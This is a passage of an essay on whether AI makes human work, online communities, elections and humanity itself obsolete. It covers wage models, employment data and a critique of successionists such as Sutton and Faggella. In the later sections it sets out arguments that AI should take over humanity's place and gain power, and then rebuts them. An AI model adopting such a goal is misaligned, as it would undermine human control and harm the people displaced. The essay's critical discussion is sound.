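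Berger and colleagues also point out that statistically combining independent judgements reliably beats either party alone. That fits the weighting formula, because a statistician can choose the weights from past results, whereas a person given a machine's advice has to guess them. But combining judgements doesn't help if the weights are wrong. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 346 managers, three investors and 20 AI models predicted how 30 new business ventures would do. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. Averaging it with the best human's ranking lowered this to 0.67. The human may still have known something useful, but averaging gave the human's ranking far more weight than its accuracy justified.

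Dividing the work with AI may suit people better than voting on it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. A person then does only the parts she does better than the AI, and she stays useful as long as such parts remain.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

An online community leaves a record of its activity, so we can see when people stop using it. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the number of new questions on the site.

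| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The steepest fall in questions came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they had already dropped by nearly two fifths since 2016. One reason may be that the site treated newcomers badly. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent met obstacles: moderators closed the question, nobody replied, or other users marked it down without explanation. Losing users this way is different from being made obsolete by a better alternative. But people kept asking more than a million questions a year despite years of this treatment, so it can't explain most of the collapse.

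The number of new questions on Stack Overflow also doesn't show how many people read it, and the company itself considers that number a poor measure of the site, according to Techzine. About 24 million questions and 36 million answers remain, and people can find what they need there without asking anything. A community that had answered every question worth asking would stop getting new ones because it had succeeded, like the polio foundation. But success can't fully explain the drop in questions either, because programmers keep getting new tools and new problems.

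Whether Stack Overflow is obsolete depends on whose purpose we consider. It is mostly obsolete for a programmer who just wants her code to work, because a chatbot answers at once and doesn't scold her. But when she asked in public, she also helped everyone who later had the same problem, even if she never meant to, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot helps only her. Each programmer can therefore be right to stop asking in public, even though programmers as a group lose a record that is still useful to them.

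AI companies also lose a source of up-to-date training data. They trained their models on Stack Overflow's answers, which anyone may copy under certain licence conditions, but PPC Land notes that the newest entries increasingly describe an older generation of tools. It is uncertain how much this matters, because Google has made about 40 million documents about its software available for machines to read, and an AI that can run code can test whether a solution works. Manuals are less helpful when they are wrong, which is often why people asked on Stack Overflow. When a programmer tells a chatbot that its answer failed and something else worked, the company that runs the chatbot may learn from this, but other people don't.

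Wikipedia's position is different, because AI uses it more while people visit it less. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8 per cent over a year, while total visits rose because automated programs were collecting its pages. The fall in human traffic is small compared with Stack Overflow's, and it doesn't measure whether the articles have become less useful. Somebody who reads an AI's summary of a Wikipedia article still relies on the volunteers who wrote it.

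The restaurant pays the farmers, however, whereas Wikipedia asks its visitors for donations, and most of its new editors start out as readers. If visitors stop coming, Wikipedia could lose volunteers even though more people than ever depend on their work. An AI would make that work obsolete only if it could itself find sources, argue over what they show, and settle on a wording in a place where anyone can check the argument, as the editors do now.

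### Would an accurate AI make elections obsolete?

Some people defend voting as a way of finding good answers. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how well it can work. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If finding good answers were the only reason to hold elections, a machine that was right 99 per cent of the time would be better than these voters. Real voters also make many of the same mistakes, because they watch the same news. And if each voter is more often wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong than a single voter.

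AI isn't yet a proven guide to policy. A voter needs to know what would happen *if* a government cut taxes or made a vaccine compulsory, and AI has been weak at conditional questions like these. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It also reports that experts in late 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Nothing suggests that the weakness on conditional questions is permanent, so we can suppose that an AI overcomes it.

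An AI that accurately predicted the effects of policies would still provide only part of what an election does. It might predict correctly that one budget will shorten hospital queues and another will leave people with more to spend, but citizens disagree about which they prefer. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that people vote on goals and prediction markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. An accurate AI could replace those markets while people continued to vote on goals.

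Perhaps the AI could predict the votes as well. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer questions a single citizen and works out from his answers how the whole country would have voted, so nobody goes to the polls. Even if the computer is perfectly accurate, something seems to have gone wrong. A woman hasn't sold her house just because an estate agent correctly predicts that she would accept an offer. Unlike the prediction, her acceptance changes who may live there. On this view, a vote likewise changes something, as well as giving information about what voters want.

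In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how a country should be run, but denies that this gives them any right to run it. He would answer an expert who claimed to be in charge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who the wise rulers are.

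Estlund thinks results matter. If only fairness mattered, he points out, we could settle everything by flipping a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. He holds that elections have authority partly because they tend to do better than chance. But they only have to do better than the alternatives that all reasonable people could accept. So on his view, a more accurate alternative does not by itself make elections obsolete.

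His argument is less secure against AI than against human experts because it depends on what people could reasonably reject. An AI can build up a public record of forecasts, and if that record were long and excellent, someone who ignored it would start to look unreasonable. But accurate forecasts wouldn't show that the AI can judge which outcomes are worth wanting. Citizens would also have good reason to ask who trained the AI and whether it might favour its trainers.

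Philosophers who judge democracy by its results find the question about the boss less troubling. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people. Voters exercise such power just as kings do, so they are entitled to it only if it leads to better outcomes than the alternatives. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares democracy to a hammer, which we should keep only until we find a better tool. Unlike a patient, who can ignore his doctor, a citizen can't ignore a bad law that his neighbours voted for, so he has a complaint if they chose it carelessly when something wiser was available. If Arneson and Brennan are right, elections could become obsolete like any other tool.

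The results that matter include much more than accurate answers, though. Amartya Sen has argued that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy, because a government that must face voters and a free press has a strong reason to prevent one. Voters don't need to know anything about grain supplies for this to work, as long as they can remove a government that lets people starve. An AI that knew how to prevent a famine couldn't replace elections unless whoever controlled it also had a reason to prevent one. While that is in doubt, even someone who cares only about results should want to keep elections.

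The two sides reach different conclusions if the AI is both wiser than voters and impossible to corrupt. Brennan's argument would then favour letting it govern whether or not people agreed, while Estlund's would require that they could reasonably accept its rule. Voters might also decide to put such an AI in charge. Its authority would then come from the election, and they would still need elections to reverse that decision.

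## Can human work and skill become obsolete?

Most workers can't keep their jobs just by deciding to, the way voters can keep elections going, because somebody else decides whether to employ them. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a man on an engineering team who dreads the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude, Anthropic's AI system, usually takes only minutes to solve a problem that has stumped the team. He doesn't mind getting the solution, but he does mind that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels interchangeable, or even obsolete.

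### Four forms of human obsolescence

Danaher would ask whether the engineer really is obsolete, and in how many activities. Obsolescence is *actual* if a person can't meet the standard, and *perceived* if she or other people believe she can't. It is *narrow* if it concerns a few activities and *general* if it concerns a broad range, perhaps all. Danaher treats both distinctions as matters of degree.

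| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | A human computer's arithmetic can't compete with a machine's. This has happened. | A person can't meet any standard that matters to anyone. Danaher is unsure that this is possible. |
| Perceived | An employer wrongly assumes that an older applicant can't do the job. This has happened. | A family wrongly thinks that a grandfather has nothing left to contribute. Danaher finds this plausible. |

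The engineer may be in two of these positions at once. If Claude reliably solves hard problems faster than he does, he is actually obsolete for that purpose. But his colleagues may be wrong to stop consulting him about which problems are worth solving, or whether a solution will work in the factory.

Danaher doubts that people could become obsolete for everything, because they keep finding new purposes and because they value some activities, such as games and friendships, mainly for their own sake.

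He adds three qualifications. Illness or injury can leave someone unable to do almost anything, as in a persistent vegetative state. A society built around paid work may adapt too slowly, leaving what Marxists call a "surplus population" of people no longer needed for production. Finally, people can lose out to each other even in activities they enjoy for their own sake. For example, a chess player may lose a place in the club team to a stronger human player, though not to a chess program.

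Even without these qualifications, the argument shows only that people can stay occupied, since finding something worth doing doesn't make them useful to anyone else. Some activities do both, because someone else wants a human to do them. A lonely neighbour may want a visit from a person rather than a machine, and the visitor may enjoy it as much as she does. Spectators still follow the best human chess players, although a phone can beat them. But few people earn a living from chess, and nobody pays the visitor. Someone who depends on wages needs work that is worth more to an employer than it costs to employ her.

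### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Economists have an argument that people could still find paid work even if machines were better at everything. It rests on *comparative advantage*, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other work to do a given task. Suppose an AI and a person can each write reports or check records. If the person gives up fewer reports for each record checked than the AI does, the person has the comparative advantage in checking records, even if the AI is faster at both tasks.

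| | Reports per hour | Records checked per hour | Checks given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The AI is faster at both writing reports and checking records, but its lead is smaller in checking, so the person has the comparative advantage there. In an hour she checks six records, which saves the AI three minutes, enough time for it to write three more reports. She could have written only one report herself in that hour.

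So comparative advantage means that a firm can gain by hiring her at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. The firm could get the same six records checked by buying three minutes of computing, so it won't pay her more for the hour than those three minutes cost. If computing costs $10 an hour, the most she can earn is 50 cents an hour. If it costs $1,000, the most she can earn is $50. The federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour, so computing would have to cost at least $145 an hour before a firm could profitably hire her there.

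Employing people also takes time and resources beyond their wages. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist interviewed by 80,000 Hours, accepts that people would in principle be employable at some wage, but thinks that companies run by machines might not find them worth the trouble. He points out that employers don't want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. In the example, if the AI spent four minutes of every hour explaining the work and correcting the person's mistakes, she would take up more of its time than she saved. Similarly, working horses must have had a comparative advantage over tractors in something, but farmers still had to feed them.

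Some economists expect computing to stay scarce enough to keep wages high. Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that computing will always be limited, so people will save it for its most valuable uses and do much of the other work themselves. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this argument in which even an AI as superior to people as people are to ants might trade with them, because its time would always have some other use.

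The ceiling also depends on how much computing the job takes, so expensive computing alone isn't enough to keep it high. If better software let the AI check 1,200 records an hour, it could do the person's hour of checking in 18 seconds. With computing at $1,000 an hour, her ceiling would fall from $50 to $5. An hour of computing might become more expensive because it achieved more, but its price would have to rise tenfold to restore her old wage.

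### Restrepo's economy

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of valuable work with computing, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work,

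*work done = human labour + computing used ÷ computing needed per unit of work*

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests this could include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and academic economics.

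Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not leave any of the bottleneck work entirely to people. Suppose AI only wrote reports and people only checked records. As the supply of computing grew, there would be more reports but no more checked records. If the economy needed both, AI would have to start checking records too, and the cost of AI checking would set the price of human checking.

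In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

*output = A × (computing available + computing that human labour saves)*

Here *A* is the value of the output that one more unit of computing produces. A worker earns the most in the job that would need the most computing to replicate, and her pay is *A* times that amount. For the woman checking records, that amount is three minutes of computing. Supplementary work pays less than the cost of the computing needed to replicate it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

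Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and if people do keep such jobs, it will be because their labor is cheap. Fortune (2026) overstates his view by reporting that he concluded AI won't take over most human work because most of it isn't important enough.

Workers' share of total income falls towards zero in the model because the supply of computing grows and the supply of people doesn't. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that all the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, the computers match only a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the contribution of several billion brains negligible. However, a brain's computing power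 is a poor guide to wages, because pocket calculators replaced the work of people employed to do arithmetic with a minute fraction of the operations that a brain performs.

Workers' total wages can rise even if their share of a growing economy shrinks. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, people already work where they add the most to output, so moving these workers into the zone can't raise total output. They must therefore already add at least as much outside the zone, and their wages equal what they add.

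This guarantee covers only the total, so some workers can lose while others gain. Restrepo also compares wages with those in an economy where people do all the work, so wages might rise while AI makes people more productive and later fall a long way without dropping below that level. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, which the workers might not be able to afford if data centres bid up the price of both. Restrepo replies that wages and the income from land would still rise together, and that people own the land. That helps a landowner more than a tenant farmer, who has to pay the higher rent.

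The wage ceiling applies only to work that machines can replicate. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best human ones, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that patients would insist on a person. He may be right about a patient who just wants to feel less anxious. But a Catholic who wants a priest to hear her confession can't get that from a machine, however good its advice. If people spent much of their new wealth on services that only a person can provide, the wages of people who provide them could keep rising.

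Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous discussion possible. The definition also means that we can't use the model to predict whether AI will be able to do all work, since Restrepo assumes that it will.

Restrepo concludes that AGI doesn't make human skills obsolete but "revalues" them, because they still save computing. By that standard, though, the human computers didn't become obsolete either. Someone who multiplies two numbers by hand still saves a machine a tiny amount of electricity, but nobody will hire her to do it. For an employer, a skill is obsolete when it is worth less than the cost of employing the person who has it. Restrepo's own title also suggests obsolescence. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would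 not be missed."

How suddenly workers lose income depends on what is holding automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but computing is too expensive, they automate it gradually as the price falls, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate the job, a worker may earn a large premium until somebody finds a method, and then her wage can drop immediately.

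### What has happened to employment

The clearest sign so far of falling demand for human work is among young workers. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a November 2025 study by Stanford economists. The study found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent, relative to other workers, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Employment had not changed among older workers or in unexposed occupations.

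Employment in one group can fall by 16 per cent relative to another even if the group loses far fewer than 16 per cent of its jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 95 in the first group and rose from 100 to 113 in the other, the first would be 16 per cent behind with only 5 per cent fewer jobs. The age group could also shrink without any dismissals, because workers leave it when they turn 26 and firms may hire too few graduates to replace them.

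AI may not be the only cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young programmers, were ending a hiring boom that began during the pandemic. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm. This removes shocks that affect all of a firm's workers equally, but a firm short of money may cut its junior programmers first. The measure of exposure also estimates which tasks AI could do, not what each firm used it for.

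Other evidence shows much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to their pay or hours. But the study's data ended in 2024, before the more capable systems of the past two years.

Some employers may also have cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do. That would be perceived obsolescence, though applicants would still miss out on the income. The evidence fits a narrow loss of demand for beginners in some occupations better than a general one, and it is uncertain how much AI contributed even to the narrow loss.

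Making workers more productive doesn't always reduce the number of jobs. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one person to watch them. The machines don't lead customers to buy much more food, so the shop needs fewer workers. But if AI halved the cost of designing a house extension, many more people might want one, and architects might have as much work as before.

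### Forecasts of general obsolescence

General obsolescence is still a forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues, describes a fictional company that uses AI to speed up AI research. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI can do what a computer science degree teaches, and junior programmers are in trouble, while people who can manage teams of AIs are doing very well. By mid-2027, most of the company's own researchers can't contribute anything useful, and some do harm by interfering. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that much of the scenario is guesswork. Kokotajlo's median estimate is now that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

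Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which people who don't rely on AI can't compete. In a 2023 Guardian interview, she described companies losing to rivals that used AI to make their decisions, and countries losing wars because they had only human generals. In *What we're doing here*, Cotra introduced the blog she writes with the journalist Kelsey Piper as an attempt to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper call for a halt before anyone trains a model powerful enough "to obsolete humans entirely".

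Cotra's regime doesn't by itself make everyone obsolete. An accountant who refused to use a spreadsheet would be uncompetitive today, but accountants still have work. People who relied on AI would stay useful if they improved its decisions. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. A company might still keep a human chief executive to approve whatever the AI proposed, but that wouldn't improve its decisions.

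The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology even when it works. They also think that capability is a poor guide to reliability. Tawil cites their finding that nearly two years of rapid progress in AI's capabilities brought only modest gains in how consistently it performs. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, somebody may still have to check everything it produces, but people stay useful for this only as long as they catch mistakes that another AI would miss.

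Tests of AI on realistic work support both sides. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges preferred the work of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, to a professional's or called it a tie 83 per cent of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take several days, and in the same month the best system matched or beat a person's work on only 4.17 per cent of them. Newer systems have come out since, so the low score is weak evidence about what AI can't do now. But the gap between the two results shows how much the answer depends on the work tested.

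Both forecasts could be partly right. An AI company might build systems that outdo people at everything while hospitals and courts took twenty years to adopt them. People would then stay useful because the organisations around them had not changed, which is also why fax machines stayed in use. How long that lasted would depend partly on competition. Courts have no competitors, so they could resist AI for longer than law firms, which can lose clients to cheaper firms if they refuse to use it.

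### Tasks, skills and learning

If AI takes over a task, it doesn't follow that people can stop learning to do it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Task obsolescence*: most people no longer need to do the task, such as grinding grain or calculating with logarithm tables.
- *Skill obsolescence*: the technique is less worth teaching, though specialists may still need it. A doctor may leave a calculation to a machine but still has to notice when the answer makes no sense for the patient.
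- *Formative obsolescence*: the practice through which people acquired an ability no longer matters, because they can get the result without it.

A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants the student to learn to weigh evidence and answer objections. She doesn't need another account of the war. AI can write one, but that gives the student no practice in judgement.

Yao tests the case for learning by imagining an AI that makes no mistakes in pursuing the goals people give it but has no authority to choose them. People would still need to be able to set and revise its goals, justify relying on its results, challenge its decisions and refuse to use it. They would also need to take part in the practices through which they learn to do these things. A city with a perfect traffic model would still have to decide whether fast journeys or safe streets matter more. Yao calls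 the loss of these abilities *capacity dissolution* and warns that it can look like progress at first. A benefits office may make quicker and more accurate decisions while its staff gradually lose the ability to explain them.

The argument is conceptual, and Yao doesn't claim to have measured any such loss. It depends heavily on the assumption that AI has no authority to set goals. If people gave it that authority, they would have less use for the abilities on Yao's list, though they might regret losing them. Even if judgement still matters, the old exercises may not be the best way to teach it. A student might learn as much about evidence by finding the flaws in an AI's essay as by writing her own. Yao accepts that some exercises will disappear, and proposes that schools test whether students can defend and revise work they did with AI.

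A skill can still be needed after a machine takes over the task, as flying shows. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had almost no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots now practise for such emergencies in simulators, where the only purpose of the flight is to train them.

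Many professions have never had to pay separately for training. A law firm that had its junior lawyers read contracts was also training its future partners. If AI reads the contracts, the juniors become obsolete for that work, but the firm still needs them to become partners. It may still decide not to hire them, because a lawyer it spends years training can leave for a competitor. If every firm reasons that way, the profession will run short of experienced lawyers, even though each firm still wants to hire them.

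## Would a more capable successor make humanity obsolete?

A law firm that hands its contracts to an AI still decides what the contracts are for. Some AI researchers and writers expect people to lose that role too, and think people should welcome the loss. They look forward to a *successor*, an AI or other being that takes humanity's place, and other people call them *successionists*. Successionists disagree about why the change would be good, and their reasons matter because humanity could become obsolete only for a purpose that the successor served better.

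### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential case for succession in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that life may have begun with clay crystals that copied their own flaws, until organic molecules took over the copying. Moravec thought a second takeover was under way. People pass on a great deal through books and machines as well as genes, and he expected this culture to need human bodies only until machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves.

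He also expected the machines to win any competition with people. A machine merely as clever as a person would cost less to make and keep, and engineers could design it for its job.

Moravec approves of the succession he forecasts, most clearly in *Robot* (1999), where he calls the machines our progeny and says we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The purpose he assumes is the continued growth of knowledge and ability, whoever has them. Without that purpose, it is hard to see why people would have to contribute in order to stay.

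The comparison with children doesn't give a reason either. Parents leave the world to their children because parents die, not because the children are cleverer. Moravec hoped the machines would give humanity a comfortable retirement. But when one generation of people retires, another has grown up, whereas he expected biological humanity to fade away. He thought people might avoid this by copying their minds into machines, but that would reassure only those who believe a copy of their mind would be them.

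### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
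2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI, or to people whose abilities AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. The first is doubtful because, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government forcing them to. Giving up those chemicals was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence would be, so the example shows only that agreement is possible. The fourth step fits the relationship between people and chimpanzees, but among people, power goes to those with armies, money or votes more reliably than to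 the most intelligent. A brilliant AI might control nothing at first, though people who profited from its advice could give it more and more control.

Sutton argues separately from the four steps that succession would be good. He sees AI as a success for the old human project of understanding the mind, and he asks people to "take the point of view of the universe". On his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants and animals are *replicators*, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. People, likewise, can have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is, but designers who understood a mind could change it as they wished. Sutton thinks we should be proud of beginning the transition to design. The purpose he assumes is the universe's development towards designed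 intelligence.

The best-known AI systems don't fit his account very well. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe recent models as grown more than built, and note that their engineers admit they don't fully understand how the models reach decisions. In that respect, making an AI is still rather like having a child. Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human data, but that wouldn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

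### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, says openly that he wants a successor. In June 2025 he invited about 100 people to a symposium in San Francisco on what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a Wired report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life instead of humanity.

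His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Once artificial general intelligence exists, humanity will probably fade out before long.
2. People won't have much control over this, but they may be able to influence what comes next.
3. Life should go on expanding into new places and new forms.
4. A sufficiently capable successor could carry life further than people can, and would have more moral value than all of them.
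5. So people should try to build such a successor, rather than an AI that always serves them as a tool.

The purpose is to expand life and what living things can do. In Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella speaks of keeping "the torch of life" alive through an intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

The fourth step is the weakest. In the definition that Sutner quotes, Faggella's worthy successor surpasses all of humanity in intelligence, capability and ability to survive, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. "Subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three. But tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, have survived exposure to open space, and nobody thinks this makes them worth more than astronauts. A surgeon is also more capable than her baby, but that doesn't make her life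 worth more.

Elsewhere Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious, which is a better reason to care about it. Nothing would be good or bad for machines without experience, even if they filled a galaxy. The astronomer Martin Rees also makes consciousness the condition in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025), an interview in The Trajectory, a series Faggella hosts. But if the machines were conscious, it would follow only that people must consider their interests, just as people must consider their neighbours' interests without having to give them their houses.

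### From prediction to approval

In the summary of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton moves from a prediction to a recommendation in a single sentence. He writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Sutton's sentence needs a further premise to make that move. The premise could be that we should embrace whatever is inevitable, but that is false. A woman who learns that she has inherited the gene for Huntington's may need courage, but she has no reason to welcome the disease. Sutton could instead say that each new stage of the universe is better than the last, but being later doesn't make a stage better, as the tapeworm's loss of its gut shows.

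The appeal to inevitability also fits badly with pride, because nobody deserves much credit for a succession that would happen whatever people did. If people can affect how it happens, they have to decide which kind to support, and the four steps don't help them decide. Patel made this point with the example of pre-revolutionary Russia, where someone who thought the tsar was ruining the country still had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good".

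Faggella is more careful, because part of his advice makes sense if his forecast is right. If humanity is going to fade out anyway, people may as well try to leave something good behind, as a dying person makes a will. But a will prepares for a death that is coming anyway, whereas Faggella makes a successor the aim of building advanced AI. People who built it for that reason would help make his forecast come true.

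People arguing about AI may often leave their value judgements unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Speakers stated about 95 per cent of their forecasts openly, but left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements implicit. The second figure is less certain because the models had to infer the unstated judgements. The interviews also covered much more than succession. Still, a listener who hears only a forecast that AI will succeed humanity may mistake the speaker's approval of that outcome for part of the forecast.

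*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay, argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, so people are drawn to ideologies that present human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain why some people find succession attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane agree with much of the successionists' forecast but find it alarming. They start from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, because it could design better machines itself. Human inventors would then be obsolete in the ordinary sense that nobody would need them.

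But they mainly fear that a superintelligence would use the planet's resources without caring whether people existed. That indifference isn't a judgement that people are obsolete. A builder who drains a pond may kill the frogs in it, but they haven't stopped being useful to him, because he never had a use for them. The frogs wouldn't be any safer if he did have a use for them. Hunters drove Steller's sea cow to extinction because they wanted its meat.

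The paper is better on inevitability, where El Louadi and Ben Romdhane point out that laws and politics affect what people build, so a forecast of superintelligence doesn't settle what will happen. This counts against Sutton's view, but also against their own appeal to "Gabor's Law", which says that people end up doing whatever technology makes possible. Although scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, nobody is yet known to have cloned a person.

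Their other worry is that people will gradually give up thinking critically. If that happened, critical thinking would be obsolete only in the sense that people had stopped using it, like the word *overmorrow*. The loss would be bad because they would still need it.

### When may something better take over?

Sutton and Faggella both need an argument of this form:

1. Humanity serves some purpose.
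2. A successor would serve it better.
3. So the successor may take humanity's place.

The same argument works for an engineer who replaces her slide rule with a calculator. It works without any question of consent because the slide rule matters to her only as a means of calculating and is hers to replace.

Being better at raising children doesn't give anyone a right to take over from a child's parents. Suppose a boy's neighbours are richer, more patient and better at helping with homework than his parents. A court that protects children from harm won't move him next door on those grounds, even if he would do somewhat better there. His parents have a relationship with him that the neighbours don't. Similarly, a well-run country may not annex a badly run neighbour to improve its hospitals. Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", applies here too.

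The philosopher Eric Dietrich gives a moral version of the argument in Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone*. He thinks evolution has left people with a tendency to abuse one another that education won't cure. He proposes building machines with our better qualities and letting them replace us. Most people already accept treating one another decently as a purpose, unlike the development of the universe. But they want less abuse because it harms the victims, and Dietrich's plan would eliminate the victims too.

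Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, disputes the argument's second step. He acknowledges what he calls the "lure of surrender". If machines become better than people at almost everything, it can seem selfish to stand in their way, and handing over responsibility might be a relief after all the suffering people have caused. Stewart replies that machines will never have a central nervous system, which lets people feel pain, fear and love. He argues that only a being with such feelings can fully understand what its actions do to others, and that without this understanding it can't have a reliable ethics or be fit to lead the universe. He compares an AI that imitates empathy to a psychopath.

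Stewart is right that saying kind things doesn't show that a machine cares about anyone. But his argument goes wrong in several places. He asserts that nobody can ever manufacture or simulate a central nervous system, and that one has to grow. Even if he is right, somebody might grow one and connect it to a computer. Feeling pain isn't enough for ethics either, since mice feel it, and so have most torturers. It may not even be necessary to have felt the particular kind of suffering in question. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they still know that it is wrong to burn someone. (They do feel grief and fear, so Stewart could say that they understand suffering in other ways.)

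More importantly, Stewart accepts that the leadership of the universe should go to whoever is best qualified. Sutton thinks intelligence will decide who gets power, while Stewart thinks feeling should. Both argue from the universe's point of view, and Stewart writes that it has "invested" more than three billion years in us. By his reasoning, a machine that felt more deeply than people do would have a better claim to lead. The case for humanity's survival is stronger if it doesn't depend on people being the best qualified.

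### Kant on price and dignity

Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and *dignity* suggests that a more capable successor need not make humanity obsolete. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that an equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity. He writes that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and imagination have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them. Keeping promises and helping others on principle have an inner worth that no amount of skill could match.

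Something becomes obsolete only when an alternative can replace it. For Kant, only what has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, so only that can become obsolete. A machine can make a translator's skill worthless to her employer, but it can't make the translator herself obsolete, because nothing is equivalent to her.

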